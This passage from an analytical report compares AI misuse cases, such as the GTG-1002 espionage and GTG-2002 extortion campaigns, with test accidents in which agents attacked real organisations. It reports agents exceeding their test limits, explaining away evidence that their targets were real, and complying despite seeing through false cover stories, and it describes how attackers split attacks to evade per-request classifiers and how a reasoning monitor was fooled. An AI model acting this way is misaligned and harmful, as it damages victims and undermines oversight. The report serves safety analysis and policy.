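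*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 AI incidents, takes the opposite approach and codes misuse by the use that led to the harm, whether or not the system worked. It also assigns each incident to the first layer at which harm occurred, such as the system's own behaviour or people's use of it. These rules avoid much of the argument about GTG-1002, but they leave out whether Claude should have refused.

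| Scheme | Likely code for GTG-1002 | What the coder must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Whether any run knew enough to add misalignment |
| Ngo | A misaligned coalition | Whether spying is a grab for power, and whether a deceived model can be a member |
| Slattery and colleagues | "Other", intentional, after deployment | Whether to name the human, the AI or both, and whose expectations count |
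| *The Agent Incident Registry* | The agent acted | Whether the human approvals change anything |
| Sophos | AI-orchestrated | How much human involvement is still minimal |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Misuse, with the harm arising through people's use | Very little, because the model's failure to refuse doesn't count |

Splitting the question works best when the coder can record more than one answer. GTG-1002 is hard to classify largely because the coder has to pick one cause. A record could instead name the operators as the people who wanted the harm and Claude as the system that carried out most of it, and this would leave out very little.

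### A lie about permission and a mistake about reality

GTG-1002's operators lied to Claude, saying that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic's evaluators wrongly believed that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, and told it so. In both cases Claude attacked real organisations after the people in charge had given it a false account of the work.

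A model may behave the same way whether or not the person prompting it is honest. If the spies had copied Anthropic's test prompt word for word and connected Claude to the same real website, Claude would have had the same instructions, tools and evidence about its target. There would be no reason to expect it to behave differently, even though the spies' attack would be misuse and Anthropic's would be an accident.

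The two claims do differ in content. Whether a company has authorised a test depends on an agreement that may not be recorded anywhere on its network, so Claude could examine every machine and still not find out. But an authorised test has limits, and a request that exceeds them, such as sorting a client's secrets by intelligence value, is evidence that the claim of authorisation is false.

An agent can partly check whether a target is simulated, because a real website or a public software registry leaves traces that are hard to fake. The claim that a target is simulated is dangerous because, if true, it seems to excuse any action, since nobody can get hurt. An agent can also use the claim to explain away evidence against it, because a good exercise contains realistic details, as Anthropic points out. When automated scanners began installing Mythos 5's package, the model took them for scripted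 actors in the exercise.

Anthropic concludes that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation. This seems right for Mythos 5, and equally right for a GTG-1002 sub-agent that scanned one network. It is a much weaker excuse for the runs where Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and continued.

During the break-in, the victim's position is much the same whether the cause is misuse or an accident. Someone without permission has its passwords and perhaps its customers' data. The security company that installed Mythos 5's package lost credentials to an agent, even though the agent had no information that the company existed.

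For the victim, the difference between misuse and accident comes after the break-in. Anthropic contacted the organisations it could reach and began working with them on repairs, whereas GTG-1002 seems to have passed its access to other spies. An evaluator who discovers a mistake has good reason to tell the victim what the agent took and how it got in, while a spy has strong reason to keep quiet. But the evaluator's honesty can help the victim only after somebody discovers the break-in and identifies the operator.

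The developer's position differs almost entirely between the two cases. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic was a third party that had to detect the lie from traffic and infer what the operators were doing. In its own tests, Anthropic made the false statement itself, so it knew what it had wanted, had the transcripts, and could correct the prompt and settings.

In both cases, Anthropic explains Claude's behaviour largely by a false belief that people had given it, which puts the main fault somewhere other than the model's values. This similarity calls for a little caution, although the explanation may be largely correct both times. Anthropic did say of the tests that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. But a company that sells a model has an interest in blaming the setup, just as it has an interest in blaming the user. Outsiders can't judge either explanation without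 seeing the parts of the transcripts where Claude should have begun to doubt the false belief.

### When one event is both

People who say that misuse and accident have merged may mean that one event can be both misuse and a failure of the model's training. The cases give this claim a good deal of support. They give very little support to the other possible meaning, that the distinction has become useless.

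The Mexican intrusions are the clearest case of both misuse and accident. They were misuse because the operator wanted to steal government records, and an accident because Claude, which Anthropic had trained to refuse such work, recognized the cover story as false and helped anyway. The ransom notes in the extortion campaign suggest that it was both too, since their purpose was plain from their content. The GTG-1002 case is less certain, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much evidence of malicious intent Claude had in any one run.

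Whether to call these failures misalignment depends partly on how the term is defined. Shah and colleagues define it broadly enough to cover Claude's behaviour in Mexico, but they also list training a model to refuse harmful requests among their defences against misuse. On that reading, Claude's compliance was a failure of the misuse defences and need not also be called misalignment. It is safer to describe such cases as failures of training, because if every successful attempt to persuade a model to comply counted as misalignment, most misuse of well-trained models would count too, and the term would be much less useful.

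Their own example of a mixed case runs in the other direction, with a misaligned system recruiting a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. None of the cases in the table fits this pattern. A person started every attack that somebody intended, and no malicious person joined the agents in the test incidents.

The distinction between misuse and accident is still useful when the two overlap. If an arsonist sets fire to a building and the sprinklers fail, the police and the fire inspector both have work to do. Knowing whether a person wanted the harm tells us, for one thing, whether an honest operator would have been enough to prevent it. If the people who ran GTG-1002's agents had wanted only an authorised security test, there would have been no campaign against 30 organisations. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted only a test, and its agents still attacked Hugging Face.

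## Which safeguards worked on which cases

Threat-intelligence reports mostly describe attackers who got past the first safeguard they met, since someone who gave up after a refusal is unlikely to appear in one. The cases are therefore better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often they succeed, though some reports give how long an operation took to discover and what ended it.

### The model's own refusal

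Refusals blocked some requests in these cases, but no report describes a refusal that ended a campaign. In Mexico, Claude was running commands on a government server about 40 minutes after it first objected. In a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, according to Anthropic, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator tried a different version of the story. The refusal may have protected those people, but the operation continued until Anthropic removed the account.

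A model can judge a request only by the information it has, and the operator supplies much of that. In a later assessment of its own test incidents, Anthropic reran parts of the Claude Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. An honest operator can supply such clues, but GTG-1002's operators told Claude that their activity was authorised.

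Mythos 5 was harder to stop. In reruns, it kept attacking even as it became clearer that the internet was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The unreleased research model, which had stopped on its own in the original incident, kept attacking in most reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. Anthropic has revised its July judgement that the incidents were mainly operational failures. It still thinks proper isolation would have prevented them, but it now also finds two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task.

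Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. They did so only after correctly stating that the scenario was a simulation, so the figures may not apply to real systems. But 30% is far too high for a developer to rely on the model alone to avoid harmful actions.

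### Checks on single requests

A classifier can block a request that the model would have carried out. It works best when the request itself is clearly harmful, such as the request for GTG-2002's ransom notes. Anthropic's most capable models now have such classifiers, and the company found no misuse of those models in its September 2026 cyber cases. This is encouraging, but attackers may have preferred models with weaker safeguards, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

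The test incidents allow a rough comparison because the developers had deliberately removed or reduced these safeguards. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's production guardrails would have detected the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. Both claims are plausible because the agents were openly hacking. For the same reason, the classifiers would probably also have blocked much of the authorised test.

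GTG-1002 showed the main weakness of checking requests one at a time. Its scaffolding split the attack into tasks that legitimate security testers also perform. A safeguard that checks each task in isolation must either block it for everyone, including the testers, or allow it for everyone.

Looking at an account's requests together can reveal much more than looking at one alone. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 honest testers for every attacker, and that attackers are twice as likely as testers to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the odds are still 500 to one that the sender is honest. If an account sends ten different requests like this, and each counts as independent evidence, the odds shift by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making the sender about as likely to be an attacker as a tester.

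Real requests aren't independent, because a tester who scans a network will probably then try some passwords. Ten ordinary steps in the usual order are therefore much weaker evidence of misuse than the calculation suggests. Better evidence is activity that honest work doesn't involve, such as pursuing 30 unrelated targets in several countries or sorting a client's secrets by intelligence value.

### Detection across a whole campaign

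The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of a software installation, a credential lookup and an outbound request that each look ordinary but form a breach when carried out in sequence.

To see that sequence, a developer has to link the requests, which in GTG-1002's case came from many accounts and sub-agents. It also needs the results of the commands, which can indicate whose systems the agent has reached and how much data it is taking. It has to keep these records long enough to compare one week with another. It needs to know what the operator had permission to do, since a break-in and an authorised test can otherwise look the same. Anthropic can get most of this from its own logs, but not what the operator was permitted to do or what the attacker did with another company's model.

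Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing signals for long autonomous sequences and for points where the model decides where to go next. The published delays show why faster detection matters:

| Case | What led to the discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean malware group, 2024 | An automated check | None; the bans came before any prompt |
| GTG-1002 | Automated detection of sustained activity | Under two weeks from the first confirmed attack |
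| GTG-2002 | Apparently a search by investigators | Perhaps a month, but the published dates conflict |
| Vietnamese infrastructure | A search by investigators | Not stated; the campaign lasted nine months |
| Mexican government networks | Outside researchers, by their own account | Not stated; the attacks lasted about seven weeks |
| Anthropic's tests | A review that OpenAI's disclosure prompted | About three months for the April incidents, seven for one in January |
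| Attack on Hugging Face | Warnings inside OpenAI | None; an alert came 11 days before the main attack began |

Automated detection caught misuse fastest, though there are only two examples. Even so, GTG-1002 had time to break into a handful of organisations, and one ShinyHunters affiliate took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Detection that takes days can cut a campaign short, but it will often come too late for the first victims.

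Anthropic took longest to find the incidents in its own tests, although it had the transcripts and nobody was trying to deceive it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after evaluations. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The earliest incident known at the time dated from April. Anthropic has since disclosed the January incident, which its first search had missed, and has scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding others as serious.

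OpenAI's alert of 27 June reached people in time, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they let the test continue. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Bans and shared warnings

The North Korean group is the best example of an early ban. Anthropic automatically banned two of the group's four accounts on the day they were created, 22 October 2024, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. The accounts used network addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already published, which probably explains how Anthropic caught them. If so, this is also the clearest success for sharing such indicators. But the ban only kept the group off Claude,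 and outside researchers say its campaign went on to compromise more than 140 victims.

A ban is less useful against someone with a stolen API key, because they can switch to another key. The closest equivalent in a test is to stop the test, which works much better because nobody involved wants to evade the decision.

Warnings from outside helped with both kinds of case. Anthropic first identified the Central African operation after a tip from a group that investigates Wagner, the Russian mercenary organisation. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Server addresses can help a developer recognise a known attacker, but they would not have helped Anthropic find its own mistake, which required a description of what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

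### Who gives the approval

Human approval protects against accidents because the person who gives it wants to prevent the harm, but in misuse that person wants the harm to happen. If the choir volunteer has to confirm each change to the live website, she can stop her agent from accidentally deleting half the pages.

The extortionist seems to have turned confirmations off to save time. GTG-1002 kept its approval points to control when the attack escalated, choose which data to keep, and probably catch some of Claude's false claims. Neither arrangement protected the victims. If Anthropic had made confirmations compulsory, the extortionist could still have approved each action.

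Human approval could have helped in Anthropic's tests, where each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work without a human turn. An evaluator asked to approve an attack on a real company would presumably have refused. But people can't properly review every command in more than 100,000 test runs, and they may start approving requests out of habit. An honest person can also make the wrong decision, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

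Approval can prevent misuse only if it comes from someone other than the operator. The developer can fill this role by blocking certain actions in a way that the operator can't switch off. The target's owner is a better choice, because the owner has the most to lose and is the person whose permission operators falsely claim to have in their cover stories. But the developer usually has no contact with the owner.

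### A risk score that can do without intent

The risk score that Guru and colleagues gave each banned account, called the AI Risk Enablement Score or ARiES, ranks misuse by how much attention it deserves. It is the sum of three components:

- **Threat, 0 to 35 points:** how clear the harmful intent is, the person's technical skill, signals from threat intelligence, and attempts to avoid detection.
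- **Vulnerability, 0 to 35 points:** how far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is. Coding agents and direct program access score highest.
- **Impact, 0 to 30 points:** the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. This works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack missing one of these factors won't. Guru and colleagues wanted a score that stays informative when a factor is absent or unclear. They imagine a beginner who means no harm but, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself.

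The accounts and points in this table are invented. The last column is the product of each component's share of its maximum, multiplied by 100.

| Invented account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest beginner whose agent makes a self-spreading exploit | 0 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 0 |
| Criminal who gets simple malware from a chatbot, with no known victim | 28 | 10 | 0 | 38 | 0 |
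| Criminal who runs a live intrusion through an agent | 28 | 30 | 24 | 82 | 55 |

Addition catches the first two accounts, which multiplication misses, but it also ranks the honest beginner above one of the criminals. That ranking is sensible for deciding which case Anthropic should examine first, but it would be a bad way to decide whom to punish, because an account with no threat points can still score 65.

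The score also counts technical skill as a threat, so an honest expert would score higher than an honest beginner who did the same thing. It can't reliably distinguish a professional tester from an attacker. Guru and colleagues scored only banned accounts, so it isn't known how many honest customers would score as high.

Intent is therefore a poor test for whether to interrupt dangerous activity, but developers still need it to decide what to do next. A developer can stop a self-spreading program before finding out what the user wanted, then help the beginner or ban the criminal once it knows. Likewise, in the test incidents, an agent's attack on a real company needed stopping whatever the evaluators had intended.

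### Measures after the test incidents

Many of the measures Anthropic announced on 31 August 2026 depend on the operator being honest. Anthropic asked outside evaluators of its unreleased models to seal the test environment, check that each challenge is solvable, and state which targets are in scope. It also advised them to word limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. An attacker builds the environment and wants the agent to reach real targets, so they have no reason to set honest limits.

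Monitoring that can interrupt an agent is more widely useful. For its internal tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Fortune reports that OpenAI now examines its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely, and CyberScoop reports that the company will alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. That would be fast enough to interrupt many of the attacks described here, if staff act on the alert.

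A developer could use the same approach on customers' agents, but would need different warning signs, since customers often have good reasons to use the internet. The developer might ask customers to declare their targets in advance. A malicious customer could lie, but the developer could then compare the declared targets with what the agent did.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of its three main incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers in Claude Code's "auto mode", which block dangerous autonomous actions, would have stopped two of the three incidents. A monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

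Misuse could get past a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning in the same way. If a GTG-1002 sub-agent had accepted that it was doing a security test, its reasoning would have described one. A monitor meant for both kinds of case should therefore give more weight to the agent's actions and targets than to its explanation.

### Verified access and its cost to testers

Strict classifiers also hinder people who repair the damage from attacks. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack, commercial models refused to help because studying an exploit looks much like building one. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an openly available model they could run on their own machines. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that the attacking agents had run without these safeguards.

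Verified access is meant to reduce this problem. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised on 6 October 2026, relaxes the safeguards to different degrees for three groups:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking for flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations only | Two weeks, but currently longer |
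| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

All tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent.

Verification makes it much harder to pose as a security tester, the usual cover story. The operators of both 2025 campaigns could simply claim to be testers, but an applicant for Red Team Access must provide evidence, such as a professional accreditation. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic relies on the team's word for this, so the program is better at verifying who the tester is than whether the target's owner has agreed.

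It also limits the value of stolen keys. Defense Access currently allows only keys that expire within seven days, and the two higher tiers allow no keys. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for about three weeks.

The burden falls mostly on small testers. An independent researcher can't get Red Team Access. A small firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Testing for clients requires a further approval. Most members must let Anthropic retain their data, which may be awkward for a firm that handles clients' secrets. Approved testers may still run into mistaken blocks. The two-day wait is long during an attack, so incident responders need to join beforehand.

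In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large organisations that secure critical software early access to its strongest models. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that this gave them time to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. It also announces wider access and a $35 million fund for open-source security.

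These drawbacks seem acceptable for work that involves breaking into live systems, because attackers have often posed as testers. They are harder to justify for malware analysis and repairs, where a wrongful refusal directly helps the attacker.

Verifying testers does little to prevent accidents. Irregular and AISI were trusted evaluators, but agents running with reduced safeguards in their tests attacked real systems. Anthropic now asks evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to give a monitor the limits of each exercise and to end any run that exceeds them. It is preparing similar rules for partners who use Mythos 5 without the usual cyber safeguards.

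## Who answers in law for what the agent did

When these safeguards fail, a court may have to decide who is responsible for what an agent did. Criminal lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem, in which one person wants a crime committed and another unknowingly carries it out.

Suppose a man fills a syringe with poison, tells a nurse it holds medicine and asks her to inject a patient, who dies. The nurse gave the injection, but common-law courts would treat the man as the murderer. Lawyers call this innocent agency. It also applies when the intermediary can't be guilty for another reason, such as being a young child. International criminal law has a similar rule, which *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* calls perpetration through another person.

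Under innocent agency, the law treats one person's act as the act of another person who had the criminal intent. The injection counts as the man's act because he meant to kill. But the rule can't supply an intent that someone never had. This limit matters a great deal when the operator is an honest company, though hardly at all when a criminal uses the agent.

### Hallevy's three models

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy proposed three ways to apply criminal law to AI: perpetration through another, natural and probable consequence, and direct liability. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* describes his work as among the more influential in the area.

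In perpetration through another, the AI is in the nurse's position. The guilty person is whoever used it to commit the crime, or a programmer who built it for that purpose. The doctrine fits the extortion campaign well, because GTG-2002 wanted the blackmail and used Claude to carry it out. GTG-2002 left much of the choice of victims to the agent, but that is no defence. Similarly, someone who sends a helper to burgle whichever houses look rich intends the burglaries even without knowing the addresses.

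The operator's guilt doesn't depend on whether the cover story fooled Claude. A human assistant who saw through the story and wrote the ransom notes anyway would also be guilty, but Claude can't be, so the operator is the perpetrator either way. A prosecutor might not need the doctrine of innocent agency and could instead treat Claude as a tool.

The natural and probable consequence rule covers offences that nobody planned but that the programmer or user should have foreseen. In one version, the person intended a crime and the AI committed a different one. If GTG-2002's agent had crashed a hospital's server while copying patient records, the operator could be guilty of the damage as well as the extortion, because anyone who releases an agent into a hospital's network should expect that kind of damage. The rule is harsh because it punishes people for offences they didn't choose, and courts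 in several countries have narrowed it.

The attempt on the Monterrey water utility's control systems is a harder case because the operator had not been looking for those systems. But the operator had asked Claude to explore the utility's network, and a prosecutor could fairly argue that an agent exploring a water utility's network was likely to find the control systems and try to get into them.

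In the other version, the person was careless but had no criminal aim. This is the version that might apply to the developers whose agents attacked real organisations during tests. It can support a conviction only for offences that a person can commit through carelessness, and hacking offences usually require knowledge or intent.

Carelessness is also hard to prove. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* discusses major obstacles, including the difficulty of predicting what a system will do and the lack of a settled standard of care for judging its makers. It would be easier to show that OpenAI's staff should have expected trouble, because they had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The article considers new endangerment offences, which would punish people for creating a danger, and ends by favouring regulation.

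### The case against convicting the model

Direct liability would make the AI itself guilty if it met both the physical and the mental requirements of an offence. The physical part is easy to show for an agent that breaks into a server, but the main objection concerns the mental part. Some of the agents at Hugging Face wrote that they had no permission to be there, which would be strong evidence of guilty knowledge if a person had written it. In a model, it shows that the relevant information affected the output, but not that anyone understood the wrong and could deserve blame for it.

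Hallevy's supporters can reply that courts convict companies, which have no minds of their own either. But a company has money to lose and managers who may behave better after a fine. A model has neither, and retraining it or switching it off needs no conviction. Convicting a model might also help the people behind it escape responsibility.

In *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giannini labels Hallevy "the AI 'Believer'", but Hallevy's position is more guarded than that suggests. In the preface to a later book, Hallevy wrote that perhaps the law should not yet impose criminal liability on technological systems, but that existing definitions of crime lead to such liability, which he called an "odd consequence", unless legislators change them.

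### What California's law counts as catastrophic

Recent AI statutes mostly require developers to prepare for serious events and report them, rather than address who is guilty. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training. Its preamble refers to risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", but its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't separate the two.

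The definition has two parts, and an event must meet both. The first is the amount of harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The second is what the model did, which must be at least one of the following:

- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
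- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

Whether the wording on cyberattacks applies depends on how closely people supervised the model, not on whether anyone wanted the attack. It could cover an agent that a thief launches and then leaves unsupervised, or one that attacks a real company during a good-faith test.

GTG-1002 is harder to classify because its attacks paused at certain points until an operator gave permission to continue. This is human intervention, and probably oversight too, in the ordinary sense of those words.

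These approvals probably count as meaningful human oversight under SB 53, which would put the campaign outside this part of the definition. The text doesn't specify whose oversight or for what purpose, and the approvals decided whether the attack went ahead. But SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful", and a few minutes spent on the summary of several hours' work may be too little to count. Oversight could also be read as supervision to prevent harm, which a spy doesn't intend to provide. The extortion campaign comes closer to meeting this part of the definition, because the operator seems to have switched confirmations off but kept giving orders.

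Oddly, this means the wording on cyberattacks excludes a criminal who supervises an agent closely but may cover one who leaves it alone, even if both do the same damage. The distinction makes more sense if the legislators were mainly worried about what models might do unsupervised, since ordinary criminal law already covers criminals who supervise their agents.

The wording on evading control fits GTG-1002 even less well, because Claude did what its user wanted and the operators, not Claude, got around Anthropic's controls. It fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face much better, since they left the test environment OpenAI had set up for them.

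On the published evidence, none of these cases comes near the required amount of harm. If all 17 of the extortionist's targets had paid $500,000, the top of the usual range, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the threshold. Repairs and lost business would add to that, but they would have to average tens of millions of dollars per target to reach the threshold. For GTG-1002, five successful break-ins would have to cost more than $200 million each, and a court would also have to treat them as a single incident. SB 53 includes intangible property, so stolen secrets might count, but it isn't obvious that copying a secret causes its loss. California enacted the law on 29 September 2025, after both campaigns, so this comparison only tests how its wording would apply to similar cases.

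### When a developer has to report

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) if it results in death or injury.

Even if no harm results, the developer must report a model that uses deception to get round the developer's own controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to bring out such deception are exempt. The Hugging Face case might be reportable, because ExploitGym was a test of hacking rather than deception, and the agents communicated through a channel they weren't supposed to have. Whether that amounts to deceiving OpenAI is debatable. The public may never learn whether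 a developer has filed a report, since California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries.

New York first took a broader approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, several kinds of event that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. These included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", unauthorised use of a model, and a critical failure of its controls. Developers would have had to report the first, which resembles an accident, and the second, which resembles misuse, even if no critical harm had yet occurred.

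That version also had a rule for harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor", such as a spy who uses someone else's model. The harm would count as the developer's only if three conditions held:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in it.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

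This standard is close to Hallevy's natural and probable consequence liability, except that here the developer has to foresee what a person will do with the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that it was narrower than California's standard, which requires only that the developer's activities "materially contribute" to the harm.

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the earlier categories with California's definition of a critical safety incident, almost word for word. It keeps the 72-hour deadline but cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The attorney general can sue for these penalties, but the act gives victims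 no right to sue, and developers can still argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer that signs it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the model directly or indirectly led to the breach. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The reporting duty and its deadlines don't depend on whether a person wanted the harm, how closely anyone supervised the model, or whether the damage reached a billion dollars.

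The developer explains the cause later, in its final report, which must describe the inputs that led to the model's harmful outputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A regulator would learn from this report whether a spy had lied to the model or an evaluator had connected it to the internet by mistake. The code separates "loss of control" from "cyber offence" when developers assess risks in advance, but combines them in incident reports. This is sensible, because a developer may have to report before it knows whose agent was responsible.

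The table applies each set of rules to the two cases as if it had been in force at the time.

| Rules | Deadline | GTG-1002 | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | No report, on the known harm | Perhaps, if the agents deceived OpenAI |
| RAISE Act, first version | 72 hours | Arguably, as unauthorised use | Arguably, as behaviour no user requested |
| RAISE Act, amended | 72 hours | No report, on the known harm | Perhaps, as in California |
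| EU code | Five days | Probably | Probably |

The code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act behind it is binding. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* warns that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. The Act's *Recital 115* says a developer should report when the "development or use" of such a model causes a serious incident, and "development" seems broad enough to include tests. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

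The code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Claude's failed attempt on the water utility's controls seems to be one. The developer doesn't have to file a separate report on a near miss, but it may have to revise its risk assessment because of one.

### The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

Nobody appears to have announced a prosecution of the people behind GTG-2002, GTG-1002 or the 2026 attacks that Anthropic disclosed. Liability is easier to establish in theory in these cases because the operators intended the crimes, but a prosecutor would first have to identify and catch them. The known court cases concern OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

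The first to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach was a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), on 29 September 2026. LASST invokes California's anti-hacking law through the state's Unfair Competition Law. It was not a victim of the attack, and bases its right to sue on the staff time and resources it spent dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. It wants a court order barring OpenAI from letting its technology enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no basis.

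Hugging Face is not a party to the lawsuit against OpenAI. Its chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, and he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power in compensation, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*.

The anti-hacking law prohibits intentional access without permission. The agents' goal was to get into Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff didn't want them to, and the doctrine of innocent agency can't transfer a program's goals to the company that runs it. LASST reasonably argues that companies can't escape responsibility "just by claiming that 'an AI did it'", but that principle doesn't establish that OpenAI intended the access. LASST's better argument is that OpenAI was aware of agents running amok without proper safeguards, a claim reported in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging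 Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026). A court would have to decide whether continuing the tests with that knowledge amounts to intentional access.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* lists several other requests in the same lawsuit, including a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, so the dispute covers more than the intrusions.

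California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. Those losses of control were not necessarily successful attacks. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of creating foreseeable dangers and ignoring warning signs. No court has yet tested these allegations.

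A public nuisance claim suits the facts better than a hacking claim because it concerns whether OpenAI's conduct unreasonably endangered the public and doesn't require that anyone intended a break-in. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000. The state is also seeking an injunction, which could cost OpenAI far more because it might restrict how the company tests its models.
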